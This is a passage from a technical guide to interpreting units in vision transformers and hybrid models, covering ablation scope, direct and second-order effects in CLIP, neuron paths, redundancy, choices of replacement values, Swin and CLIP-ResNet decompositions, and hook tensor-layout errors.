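The effects of removing a unit's response at single patches don't have to add up to the effect of removing it at all tokens. If ten patches show a dog, removing the response from one of them may not change the prediction, even though removing it from all ten does. Mean ablation, which replaces the response with its average, should use a separate average for the CLS token, because the unit's values there often differ from those at the patches.

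### What the last block can still change

In a model that classifies from CLS, the scope decides whether an ablation in the last block can have any effect at all. With the class matrix $E$, the class scores are $y = E\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^{\text{new}})$, where the final CLS vector is

$$z_0^{\text{new}} = u_0 + h_0 W_2 + b_2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad u_0 = z_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} \Big(\sum_s A_{0s}\,v_s\Big) W_O$$

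Here $A_{0s}$ is the share of its attention that CLS gives to token $s$, $v_s$ is that token's value, and $W_O$ is the head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. The MLP computes $h_0$ from $u_0$ alone, and $u_0$ depends on the other tokens only through their keys and values. The hidden activations $h_1, \dots, h_{196}$ appear nowhere in the expression for $y$. For every patch $t \geq 1$ and every unit $j$,

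$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{t,j}} = 0$$

and replacing these activations with any other numbers leaves the class scores unchanged. In ViT-B/16, this applies to 602,112 of the 605,184 hidden activations in the last block.

A hidden unit in the last block might activate strongly on every patch of striped fur and be 0 at CLS. Its label could then pass every test on held-out images even though the unit has no effect on classification. The derivation also helps check ablation code. If zeroing the last block's hidden units at the patches changes a class score, the hook is editing the wrong tokens or the wrong layer.

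The output does depend on what the patches contain when they *enter* the last block. If a patch's value $v_s$ changes by $\delta$, the head's weighted sum for CLS changes by $A_{0s}\,\delta$, so a patch with 1% of the attention passes on 1% of the change. *CODI* (2026) uses the same weighted sum to show that the training signal reaching a patch through this readout is proportional to the patch's attention share.

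Other ways of using the model lead to different conclusions. According to *Beyond [cls]* (2024), classifiers most commonly use the final CLS token, but some average the patch tokens instead and may have no CLS token. Segmentation models often apply a classifier to each patch's final vector.

| Value in the last block | CLS as output | Average of patches as output | Each patch's vector as output |
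|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units at CLS | can matter | no effect | no effect |
| Hidden units at a patch | no effect | can matter | can matter at that patch only |
| Queries at a patch | no effect | can matter | can matter at that patch only |
| Keys and values at any token | can matter | can matter | can matter |

A model can have more than one output. DINOv2's evaluation joins the CLS token to the average of the patches, so the hidden units in both the CLS and patch rows are relevant (*Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, 2023). To measure how much the choice of output matters, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado zeroed CLS throughout a small DINOv2 with registers (*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, 2026). Classification from CLS fell from 67.3% to 0.1%, but segmentation from the patches fell by only 0.7 percentage points.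 In the version without registers, segmentation fell by 37.1 points, so the patches did depend on CLS there.

### Direct and second-order effects

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final CLS vector is the sum of what the layers have added. The *direct effect* of a unit is its own term in that sum. For a hidden unit with activation $p_0$ at CLS and output weights $w$, the term is $p_0 w$, multiplied by the matrix that maps the CLS vector to the output.

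Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured the direct effects of whole layers in three CLIP models. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once with their averages over ImageNet, but left the MLPs' influence on later layers unchanged. The models' accuracy hardly fell when they classified images by comparing them with class names.

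| Model | Original accuracy | Direct effects of all MLPs replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 points |

In CLIP, the MLPs' direct contributions to the output are nearly the same for every image, so they can be replaced with their averages. Most of the direct contributions that vary between images come from the last four attention layers. The MLP in the last block affects the output only directly, which suggests that its hidden units add little image-specific information. Attention layers and MLPs could contribute differently in a classifier trained on labels.

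An MLP in an earlier block can still matter a great deal, because later attention layers read what it adds to the patches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculate this contribution for single hidden units. They call it the *second-order effect*, the part that flows from the unit through one later attention head and then directly to the output:

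1. On image $I$, unit $n$ of layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ at token $i$ and adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to the stream.
2. In a later layer $l'$, head $h$ gives token $i$ the share $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ of the attention from CLS.
3. The head's value and output matrices, combined as $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, transform what it collects and add it to CLS.
4. The matrix $P$ projects CLS into the space that CLIP's images and texts share.

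Summing over all later layers, heads and tokens gives

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_h\,\sum_i\, p_i^{l,n}(I)\;a_i^{l',h}(I)\;\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The last bracket contains only weights, so the image affects only the activations and attention shares. Suppose there is one later attention head, and a unit's activation is 4 on patch A and 1 on patch B. If CLS gives 5% of its attention to A and 60% to B, the weighted sum is 0.05 · 4 + 0.60 · 1 = 0.8. Patch A would be the unit's exemplar, but it contributes only a quarter of the effect.

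Gandelsman and colleagues compared this measure with the *indirect effect*, which they computed by replacing a unit's activations with their averages and recomputing the rest of the network. They did this for every unit in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Effect removed | Accuracy afterwards | Variance explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

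They attribute the smaller damage from the indirect ablation to later layers making up for the loss. That is plausible, but the larger drop doesn't make the second-order effect a truer measure of importance, because later layers can't compensate when terms are subtracted from a finished sum. The 29.6% reflects how much the original answer relied on these terms, while the 52.3% is what the model would achieve without the units.

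The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, and each unit's effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing the smaller effects with their averages barely changed accuracy. These results need not contradict Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a ResNet-50 channel's exemplars account for little of its total impact. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by activation, not by effect, and their total includes many small changes that would not alter a prediction. They also studied a different network.

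#### Describing what a unit adds

Although a unit's effect varies from image to image, Gandelsman and colleagues found that they could replace it with a fixed direction $r_n$, scaled by a number for each image, plus a constant. Accuracy hardly changed. They then wrote the direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j), \qquad \text{with at most } m \text{ of the } \gamma_j \text{ different from } 0$$

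The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the text most aligned with $r_n$ and fits its weight. It then picks the text most aligned with what remains of $r_n$, refits all the weights, and repeats. The candidates were either common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by a language model.

The result describes what the unit contributes to the output, whereas CLIP-Dissect and similar methods describe what activates it. For one unit, the strongest words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects showed both boats and cars. A description based on the first few images could easily have missed either the boats or the cars.

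Accuracy came close to the original only when each unit had 128 texts, far too many for a readable description. The model's shared space has 512 dimensions, so 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands could probably approximate many arbitrary directions as well. Decomposing random directions the same way would show how much of the accuracy depends on the units representing concepts that words can express.

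Segmentation is a more independent test. For each class name, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 units in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute product with the name's text vector. They averaged those units' activation maps, rescaled the average to a 0–1 range, and marked everything above 0.5 as the object. They compared the marked areas with the outlined objects in ImageNet photographs.

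| Method | Pixels correct | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency map | 67.3% | 39.3% | 61.9% |
| Attention weights alone | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.0% |
| Direct effects of attention heads | 76.5% | 58.1% | 84.1% |
| Units chosen by second-order effect | 78.1% | 59.0% | 84.9% |

The method clearly beats the attention weights but is only slightly better than the direct effects of attention heads. It shows that the units that contribute most to a class tend, as a group, to be active on the object, but it can't show that any one of the 200 descriptions is right.

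The descriptions also helped predict the model's mistakes. Images generated from words linked to the wrong class misled CLIP in 22.7% of cases when it had to tell dogs from deer, but in only 5.3% to 8.0% of cases in four other tasks. In the dog and deer task, the rate was 6.3% when the words came from indirect effects and 0.3% when they came from random units. These results support a causal role for the units, though a modest one in most tasks.

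The formula keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses units that work by changing where later heads attend. It also leaves out effects that pass through later MLPs. In a classifier trained on labels, replacing $P$ with the class matrix $E$ expresses the effect as class scores, but the text decomposition requires a space shared with language. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends decompositions of the output to models with other forms of attention, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends them to pairs of neurons and heads in CLIP's ResNets.

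### Neuron paths

Measuring one unit at a time can miss units that matter only together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, therefore look for a *neuron path*, a set with one hidden MLP unit from every block. They score a set by raising its activations together from zero to their actual values and adding up gradients along the way. With $F_x$ for the probability of the correct class and $\bar w_n$ for the selected unit's actual activation in block $n$, the *joint attribution score* is

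$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_x(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

They approximate the integral with 20 values of $\alpha$. The search is greedy:

1. Score every unit in the first block and keep the best.
2. Score each unit in the second block together with the one already chosen, and keep the best.
3. Continue to the last block.

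Wang and colleagues then set the selected units to zero or doubled them, choosing a new path for each image. They compared their paths with the most active unit in each block and with an older gradient-based search called Influence Pattern. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Most active units zeroed | Influence Pattern zeroed | Neuron path zeroed | Neuron path doubled |
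|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | +7.28 |

Removing the most active unit from every block made almost no difference in the three supervised models, which is good evidence that high activation is a poor guide to influence. A path in ViT-B/16 contains only 12 of 36,864 hidden units, so a loss of 2.40 points is substantial.

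The score is harder to interpret because the published formula multiplies every activation by every gradient. A standard joint attribution multiplies each unit's activation only by that unit's own gradient, and the total equals the change in probability. For example, if two units have activations 4 and 1 and constant gradients 0.1 and 0.3, raising both activations from zero increases the probability by 4 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.3 = 0.7, but the published formula gives (4 + 1)(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.0. The average score for ViT-L/32 was 1.0086, which can't be a change in probability because it exceeds 1. A unit with activation 10 and no effect on the output would also raise the score of any set whose gradients have a positive sum. The ablation results are therefore better evidence than the scores.

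The method identifies units that affect the output together, but it does not establish that information flows from one to the next, even though the word "path" suggests this. The formula fixes the value of every selected unit, so one selected unit cannot influence the next during the calculation.

The search selects units using the correct label, so doubling them favours the right answer by design. The accuracy gains show that the units promote the class, but the edits aren't a way to improve the model on unlabelled images. The formulas also treat a hidden unit as a single number, although it has one value per token, so anyone repeating the edits has to check the code to see which tokens were changed.

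Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only five hidden units per block and zeroing the rest. They chose the units for each class using 40 of its images and tested them on the other 10. Accuracy was still 54.1%, and they conclude that most units are redundant. However, choosing units by class gave the network information about the correct class of each test image. Keeping the most active units for each class worked almost as well, at 53.2%. A fairer test would use the same units for every class.

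### Redundant units

If two units each add 3 to the "dog" class score and the model needs only 2 to choose "dog", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so ablating units one at a time would make both look useless. Calculating each unit's contribution to the original output would give 3 for both, which is one reason to use direct or second-order effects alongside ablation.

Another option is to remove units in groups. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) ablated sets of connected units that represent a concept in vision transformers, which lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. For transformers, the paper measured accuracy rather than the change in class score because layer normalisation can shrink that change even when the decision changes.

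Units can be highly redundant. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied systems in which a language model describes images. For dogs, masking 70 neurons in the small network that connects vision to language lowered a CLIP-based score by 30%. A similar drop required masking 20,000 of the 239,616 neurons in the vision encoder. With groups that large, a comparison with random groups is essential, because removing 8% of a network may damage it whatever the units represent.

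### Compensation by later layers

Ablating a unit can also have a small effect because later components compensate for the loss, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls *self-repair*. Most of the detailed evidence comes from language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the neurons in the last MLP whose direct effects changed most after an attention head was removed, and found that most of them had been counteracting the output in the intact model.

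Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a later unit can appear to compensate for a removed one without any backup switching on. Suppose an early unit adds 5 to the correct answer's score, and a later unit that reads it always subtracts 40% of that amount. Removing the early unit also removes the later unit's −2, so the score drops by 3 instead of 5, and the later unit appears to have repaired part of the damage.

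Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal in one or two important neurons and measured how the contribution of later components changed. The relation was nearly linear over the range of naturally occurring activations. Of 81 later components in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the early signal. The components were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Opposition by later components would also fit the gap between indirect and second-order effects in CLIP, and it is simple enough to test in a vision transformer.

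An ordinary ablation correctly measures how much worse the model would be without the unit, and gives 3. Compensation is a problem only when measuring what the unit itself contributes. Holding the later layers at their original activations removes it and gives 5. Reporting both values shows how much the later layers change the result. For hidden units at CLS in the last block, the two values differ only because of the final layer normalisation.

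### Activations the model has never met

An ablation can make a unit seem more important than it is by putting the network into a state that never occurs on real images. Parodi and colleagues tested this on two small DINO models by replacing the register tokens throughout the network with zeros, averages, noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images.

| Replacement | DINOv2 with registers, classification | Segmentation | DINOv3, classification | Segmentation |
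|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Other images' registers | 67.8% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The other replacements show that these tasks need plausible values in the registers, but not the image's own values. Zeroing alone would have wrongly suggested that the registers hold essential information about each image. Replacing CLS with its average, however, reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, because its content differs between images in ways that matter for the task.

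*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same contrast for individual activation values, which is closer to ablating one unit. In CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest activations in layer 13 to zero lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages had a negligible effect. Outlier channels are the clearest case for avoiding zero ablation. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less for hidden units that are usually near zero.

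The average can be unrealistic too. A unit that is 0 on half the images and 4 on the other half has an average of 2, a value it never takes. *Resample ablation* avoids this by copying the unit's activation from another image. Parodi and colleagues also describe *optimal ablation*, proposed by Li and Janson, which in earlier work gave tighter estimates of importance than replacing activations with zeros or averages.

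Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale by comparing two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. For images, one could use a photograph with a dog and a copy with the dog edited out. If the unit's activations are $a$ and $a'$, their midpoint is $m = (a+a')/2$, and a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 keeps the original activation, 0 removes the difference between the two images, and −1 inserts the activation from the other image. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 in a photograph with a dog, 2 after the dog is edited out, and 3 on average over all images. Mean ablation has a dose of −0.5, but zeroing has a dose of −2, far beyond the change from removing the dog. Copying the value 2 from the edited photograph tests the dog's contribution more directly than either ablation, provided that the editing hasn't changed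 anything else the unit responds to.

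## Working with hybrid and windowed models

The methods described so far assume the layout of ViT-B/16, which has a single grid of patches, a class token, and the same number of channels in every block. Hybrid models and transformers with windowed attention differ in some or all of these respects. Before interpreting their units, an analyst has to work out which channels have a usable map, what the classifier takes as input, and how the code arranges the activations. The first two depend mostly on where in the network attention begins.

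| Design | Example | Channels with a usable map | Class token | What the output reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, with attention only at the end | CLIP-ResNet | All convolutional blocks | Only inside the last layer | Attention-weighted averages over positions |
| Convolutional stages, then attention stages | CoAtNet, MobileViT | Convolutional stages; later ones need checking | None | Mean over positions |
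| Both in every block | MaxViT | Layers before the first attention; later ones need checking | None | Mean over positions |
| Attention in windows, on a shrinking grid | Swin | Early blocks, to within a window or two; later ones need checking | None | Mean over positions |

The earlier advice for classifiers that average their patch tokens also applies to the models without a class token. For these models, it is best to rank images by a channel's mean over positions.

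### Where attention enters

CLIP-ResNet, the ResNet version of CLIP's image encoder, is an ordinary CNN up to its last layer, where *attention pooling* replaces the usual average over positions. A ReLU follows each block and convolution keeps the feature maps aligned with the image, so the methods for CNNs apply unchanged. The class token starts as the average of all positions, so it differs between images before any attention takes place, unlike the class token of a ViT.

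CoAtNet and MobileViT use convolution while the spatial grid is large and add attention once it has shrunk. Unlike a ResNet block, each of their convolutional blocks widens its input to more channels, applies a nonlinearity and a convolution, and narrows the result with a linear layer. No nonlinearity follows the narrow output, so there is as little reason to expect its individual channels to be meaningful as there is for those of a transformer's residual stream. The widened channels inside the block are better units to explain because they have both a nonlinearity and a spatial activation map.

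Every MaxViT block contains a convolution of this kind, then attention within small windows, then attention among positions spread evenly over the whole grid. Information can therefore cross the image in the first block, and the convolutions in later blocks don't guarantee that a map still lines up with the image. The shift test described earlier is necessary from the first block on.

Swin resembles a CNN in that its attention is local and its grid shrinks with depth, but it has no convolutional blocks. The table shows the smallest version for a 224 × 224 image, using the default settings in Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer*.

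| Stage | Grid | Pixels per position | Stream channels | Hidden MLP units per block | Blocks | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 96 | 384 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 384 | 1,536 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 768 | 3,072 | 2 | 1 |

This gives 17,664 hidden MLP units on four different grids, so IoU scores from different stages are not directly comparable, even within this model.

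Between stages, Swin joins the vectors of four neighbouring positions and passes them through a linear layer that halves their combined width. Channel 40 of one stage therefore has no particular connection to channel 40 of the next. In a plain ViT, skip connections make a channel's pictures look alike from block to block, but in Swin they do so only within a stage.

In the first block, a position can exchange information only with others in its 7 × 7 window, which covers 28 × 28 pixels. The second block shifts the windows by three positions, which extends the reach to as much as 56 × 56 pixels. By the last stage, one window covers the whole grid, so attention is global.

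The windows allow an exact version of the shift test. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer* uses only relative positions within a window, so the first block processes all windows the same way. The test compares two crops of a photograph, the second starting 28 pixels further to the right. After the first block, columns 8 to 56 of the first map must equal columns 1 to 49 of the second, apart from rounding. If they don't, the code that draws the maps is wrong. A shift of 4 pixels also moves the image by a whole position, but it changes which positions share a window. Any difference that remains after lining up the two maps shows how much the channel depends on window borders.

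#### What Swin's classifier averages

Swin applies layer normalisation at each position before it averages, so a plain mean of activations is only an approximation of what the classifier reads. Let $h_{p,j}$ be the activation of hidden unit $j$ in the last block at position $p$, and $w_j$ its output weights. The unit's direct contribution to the class scores is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49}\frac{h_{p,j}}{\sigma_p}\Big)\;E\,\big(\gamma\odot(w_j-\bar w_j)\big)$$

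Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the vector at position $p$ before normalisation, $\gamma$ holds the learned scales, $\bar w_j$ is the mean of the entries of $w_j$, and $E$ is the class matrix. Only the first bracket depends on the image. An activation of 4 at a position with $\sigma_p = 8$ counts as 0.5, while an activation of 2 at a position with $\sigma_p = 2$ counts as 1. If $\sigma_p$ varies widely between positions, the first bracket is a better measure for ranking images than the plain mean.

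### Tensor layouts that cause silent errors

CLIP-Dissect's hook, described earlier, pools over the last two dimensions of any four-dimensional output and takes token 0 of any three-dimensional output. This is correct for the models that Oikarinen and Weng studied, but other libraries arrange the dimensions of these outputs differently. In the table, dimension numbers start at 0.

| Layer | Order of dimensions | What the hook returns | Mean over the image |
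|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ResNet block | image, channel, row, column | Each channel's mean | Over dimensions 2 and 3 |
| Swin block in torchvision | image, row, column, channel | One number per row | Over dimensions 1 and 2 |
| Swin hidden states in Hugging Face | image, position, channel | The top-left position | Over dimension 1 |
| ViT block in OpenAI's CLIP code | token, image, channel | All tokens of one image | Over dimension 0, without token 0 |

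Torchvision's Swin blocks keep the channels in the last dimension, so the hook averages over columns and channels. For example, suppose an image has a 2 × 2 grid with three channels. The top row holds the vectors (1, 0, 5) and (3, 0, 3), and both positions in the bottom row hold (0, 6, 0). The three channel means are 1, 3 and 2, but the hook returns 2 and 2, the averages of the two rows. In Swin's last stage, it would return 7 numbers per image instead of 768. CLIP-Dissect would label these seven "units" without raising an error, and a label such as "sky" for the top row might look reasonable.

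Swin has no class token. Hugging Face lists its hidden states as a sequence of image positions, so token 0 is the top-left corner of the image, which measures 4 × 4 pixels in the first stage. The error of treating token 0 as a class token is harder to notice in the last stage, where global attention lets the corner position hold information about the whole image, so labels based on it may be sensible. The documentation makes this error more likely by describing the classifier as a linear layer on the final state of the CLS token, although the same page correctly defines the pooled output as an average.

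OpenAI's CLIP code, which Oikarinen and Weng include in their repository, puts the token dimension before the image dimension inside its ViT. When CLIP itself is the model to explain, taking index 0 of the second dimension therefore selects all the tokens of the first image in each batch. For 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, ViT-B/16 yields 50 × 197 = 9,850 rows of activations. CLIP-Dissect then matches row 200 to image 200, although the row holds token 3 of image 1,000. The program raises no error because every row number is also a valid image number. Batches of 100 would give 98,500 rows, and the program would stop as soon as one of a unit's exemplars had a row number above 49,999.

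A short check catches all three. Run three images through the model, and compare the hook's input, `output`, and its result, `pooled`, with the expected sizes:

```python
assert pooled.shape == (3, channels)
# only for layouts with a single token dimension:
assert number_of_tokens == rows * columns + extra_tokens
```

The first line catches the channels-last error, which gives (3, 7) instead of (3, 768) in Swin's last stage, and the tokens-first error, which gives (197, 768). A batch of three helps because no layer has three rows or tokens by coincidence. The first line doesn't catch the error of taking the corner position, because that gives the correct shape, (3, 768). The second line shows that 49 tokens fill a 7 × 7 grid exactly, leaving none for a class token, while the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 leave one. Any code that selects token 0 should require `extra_tokens` to be at least 1.

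The first line also catches a less obvious layout. Swin's attention function in PyTorch moves the windows into the image dimension, so three images become 192 rows in the first stage. If an implementation passes such a tensor through a separate module, a hook on that module receives it. MobileViT's attention can have the same effect, because it processes several interleaved sets of positions as if they were separate images.

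An even stronger test for the last layer compares values instead of shapes. The output of Swin's final layer normalisation, averaged over positions, must equal the vector that enters the classification head.

Some libraries can return feature maps in a layout that works with pooling code written for CNNs. Hugging Face returns a second copy of Swin's hidden states in the order image, channel, row, column. *Image Models*, the documentation for the EIR toolkit, lists a function that returns intermediate layers in this order by default, although the model's ordinary features have the order image, token, channel. A hook on a block still receives whatever layout the block uses internally.

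A hook may also record nothing. Torchvision's Swin and CLIP's attention pooling pass the weights of their value layers to a function without calling the layers, so hooks on those layers don't run. The layout of CoAtNet, MobileViT and MaxViT depends on the implementation, and the check is worth repeating after every change of library or version.

### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

The previous section described how to split a CLIP ViT's output into contributions from its units. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains why this doesn't work for CLIP-ResNet as a whole. The split requires the final vector to be a plain sum of layer outputs, but in CLIP-ResNet a ReLU follows every addition. If a channel holds 3 and the next block adds −5, the ReLU turns the total of −2 into 0. The result is no longer the sum of 3 and −5, so neither has a fixed share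 in it. Convolutional blocks also have no class token whose contributions one could collect.

After the last ReLU, however, only attention pooling remains, and it can be split exactly. Let $z_{i,n}$ be the value of channel $n$ at position $i$ after the model has added its position embeddings, with $i = 0$ for the class token. Head $h$ gives position $i$ the share $a_i^h$ of its attention, and its combined value and output matrix has a row $w^{n,h}$ for channel $n$. The image's vector in CLIP's shared space is

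$$M(I) = \sum_n \sum_h \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,w^{n,h} + \text{constant}$$

Each term belongs to one channel and one head, which the paper calls a *neuron-head pair*. The inner sum, which takes more computation than the other part of the formula, averages the channel's values across positions, weighted by head $h$'s attention. If a channel has the value 4 at one position and 0 everywhere else, the average is 1.2 for a head that gives that position 30% of its attention and 0.04 for a head that gives it 1%. CLIP's RN50x16, the model in the main experiments, has 3,072 channels and 48 heads, so it has 147,456 pairs.

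The researchers replaced each component's contribution with its mean plus a multiple of one or more fixed directions, then measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Replacement | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Pairs, one direction each | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Neurons, one direction each | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Neurons, two directions each | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Neurons, three directions each | 69.7% | 73.3% |

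The second row follows from the formula, although the paper presents it as a finding. A pair's contribution is always a number times the fixed vector $w^{n,h}$, so one direction must be enough. Only the neuron rows are an empirical result. A channel's total contribution combines up to 48 directions in proportions that change from image to image, and reducing it to one direction loses 3 to 4 percentage points. A single text description of what such a channel adds to the output will therefore miss something, even if the channel responds to only one kind of image.

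Pairs also make it easier to find the important parts of the layer. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping 10% of the pairs beat keeping 10% of the neurons by nearly 38% in accuracy. The comparison is fair because 10% of the neurons, with all their heads, amount to the same number of terms. But 20% of the pairs is still more than 29,000, too many to examine one by one.

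#### Do the pairs have clearer meanings?

Channel 624 contributed most on pictures of butterflies, while the pair of channel 624 and head 21 contributed most on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. To look for more cases, the researchers randomly chose six neurons from 30 whose directions closely matched an English word. They asked ChatGPT to compare the top images of each neuron-head pair with those of its neuron, then inspected about five pairs per neuron themselves. All six neurons had several pairs that seemed to represent a narrower concept.

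This shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are, since the pool contained only neurons that were already easy to name. The automatic descriptions also missed the narrower concepts. For the butterfly clothing pair, the strongest words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies". The pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

Many pairs still respond to unrelated things. To compare pairs with neurons, the researchers measured how tightly each component's top ten images cluster in CLIP's embedding space. They found many more pairs than neurons with tightly clustered images. This count favours pairs because there are 48 times as many of them. Comparing the share of pairs and the share of neurons that pass a given cutoff would be more informative.

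The pairs helped locate objects in images, with the heads contributing more than the neurons. For each class name, the researchers chose the 20,000 pairs closest to the text. For each pair, they multiplied the neuron's activation map by a map of how well the head's contribution at each position matched the class, then summed the results. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of scenes with labelled pixels, this gave a mean IoU of 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP, an earlier method, on the same network. Using only the head maps gave 24.7%, and using only the neuron maps gave 16.5%. Using only the 100 closest pairs gave 20.0%. Because the result depends on adding up thousands of pairs, it is weak evidence about the meaning of any single pair.

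A test with five pairs per concept comes closer to checking individual descriptions. In a dataset of car photographs sorted by year, the pairs closest to "yellow" or "convertible" tended to contribute more when that concept was present, with average correlations of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These two concepts were chosen, and testing a larger set would show how often the method works.

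Attention pooling can also mislead anyone drawing maps. In CLIP-ResNet, the class token always gave a very large share of its attention to the last position, the bottom-right corner of the image. The researchers found fewer than 18 neurons that control this, similar to the register neurons in ViTs, but the position showed no unusually large activations beforehand. A plot of the average attention per position would therefore reveal the problem, but a histogram of vector lengths would not.

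### Decomposing the output of Swin and MaxViT

CLIP-ResNet's pairs cover only the last layer of one family of models. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) takes a more general approach, and it covers both Swin and MaxViT. Its first algorithm, RepDecompose, starts from the model's final vector and works backwards through the recorded computation:

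1. If an operation is linear, apply it to each term of the sum separately.
2. If it adds or averages over heads or positions, split it into one term for each.
3. Stop at a nonlinear operation, or at the input of an attention layer or MLP.

The algorithm treats layer normalisation as linear by holding the mean and standard deviation fixed at their values from the original run. It automatically applies Swin's merging of neighbouring positions to the contribution of an early block. Windowed attention and the two kinds of attention in MaxViT need no separate derivation.

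The resulting terms are vectors in the model's own space, which has no connection to text. A second algorithm, CompAlign, therefore learns a linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space for every component $i$. With $c_i$ for the component's contribution, it minimises

$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top}f_i - I\rVert$$

The first part brings the sum close to CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the same image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so a feature that dominates a component before the mapping still dominates it afterwards.

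The maps were tested on DeiT-B/16, a plain ViT trained on ImageNet, but not on Swin or MaxViT. Each component was described by the ten classes that best matched it, once using the model's own classification head and once using CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the descriptions were identical between the two methods, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map. Counting approximate matches would raise both figures, but the CLIP descriptions are evidently a loose guide to what a component contributes.

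The components are whole attention heads and whole MLPs. The researchers ranked each component by how closely its contribution follows the model's full output for a feature such as colour or location, then used the rankings in several tasks.

| Result | Swin | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|
| Components analysed | 134 | 156 |
| Agreement with a CLIP-based ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Segmentation, pixels correct | 71.4% | 71.6% |
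| The same with Grad-CAM | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Waterbirds, worst group before → after ablation | 83.4% → 87.1% | 77.7% → 81.4% |
| Waterbirds, average over groups | 92.7% → 94.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% |

The agreement in the second row is weak evidence that the maps into CLIP's space are right, because both rankings use the same maps. The Waterbirds results are better evidence because they come from changing the model. The dataset contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. The researchers replaced ten components linked to location, but not to birds, with their averages. Accuracy rose most for birds on the wrong background, as expected if these components carry information about the background. Ablating ten random components would show how much of the gain depends on which components are chosen.

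In Swin and MaxViT, groups of components responded strongly to a single feature, but individual components did not. In MaxViT, replacing the direct contributions of the last four layers with their averages hardly changed accuracy. This is the redundancy described in the previous section, so ablations in these layers should include groups of units.

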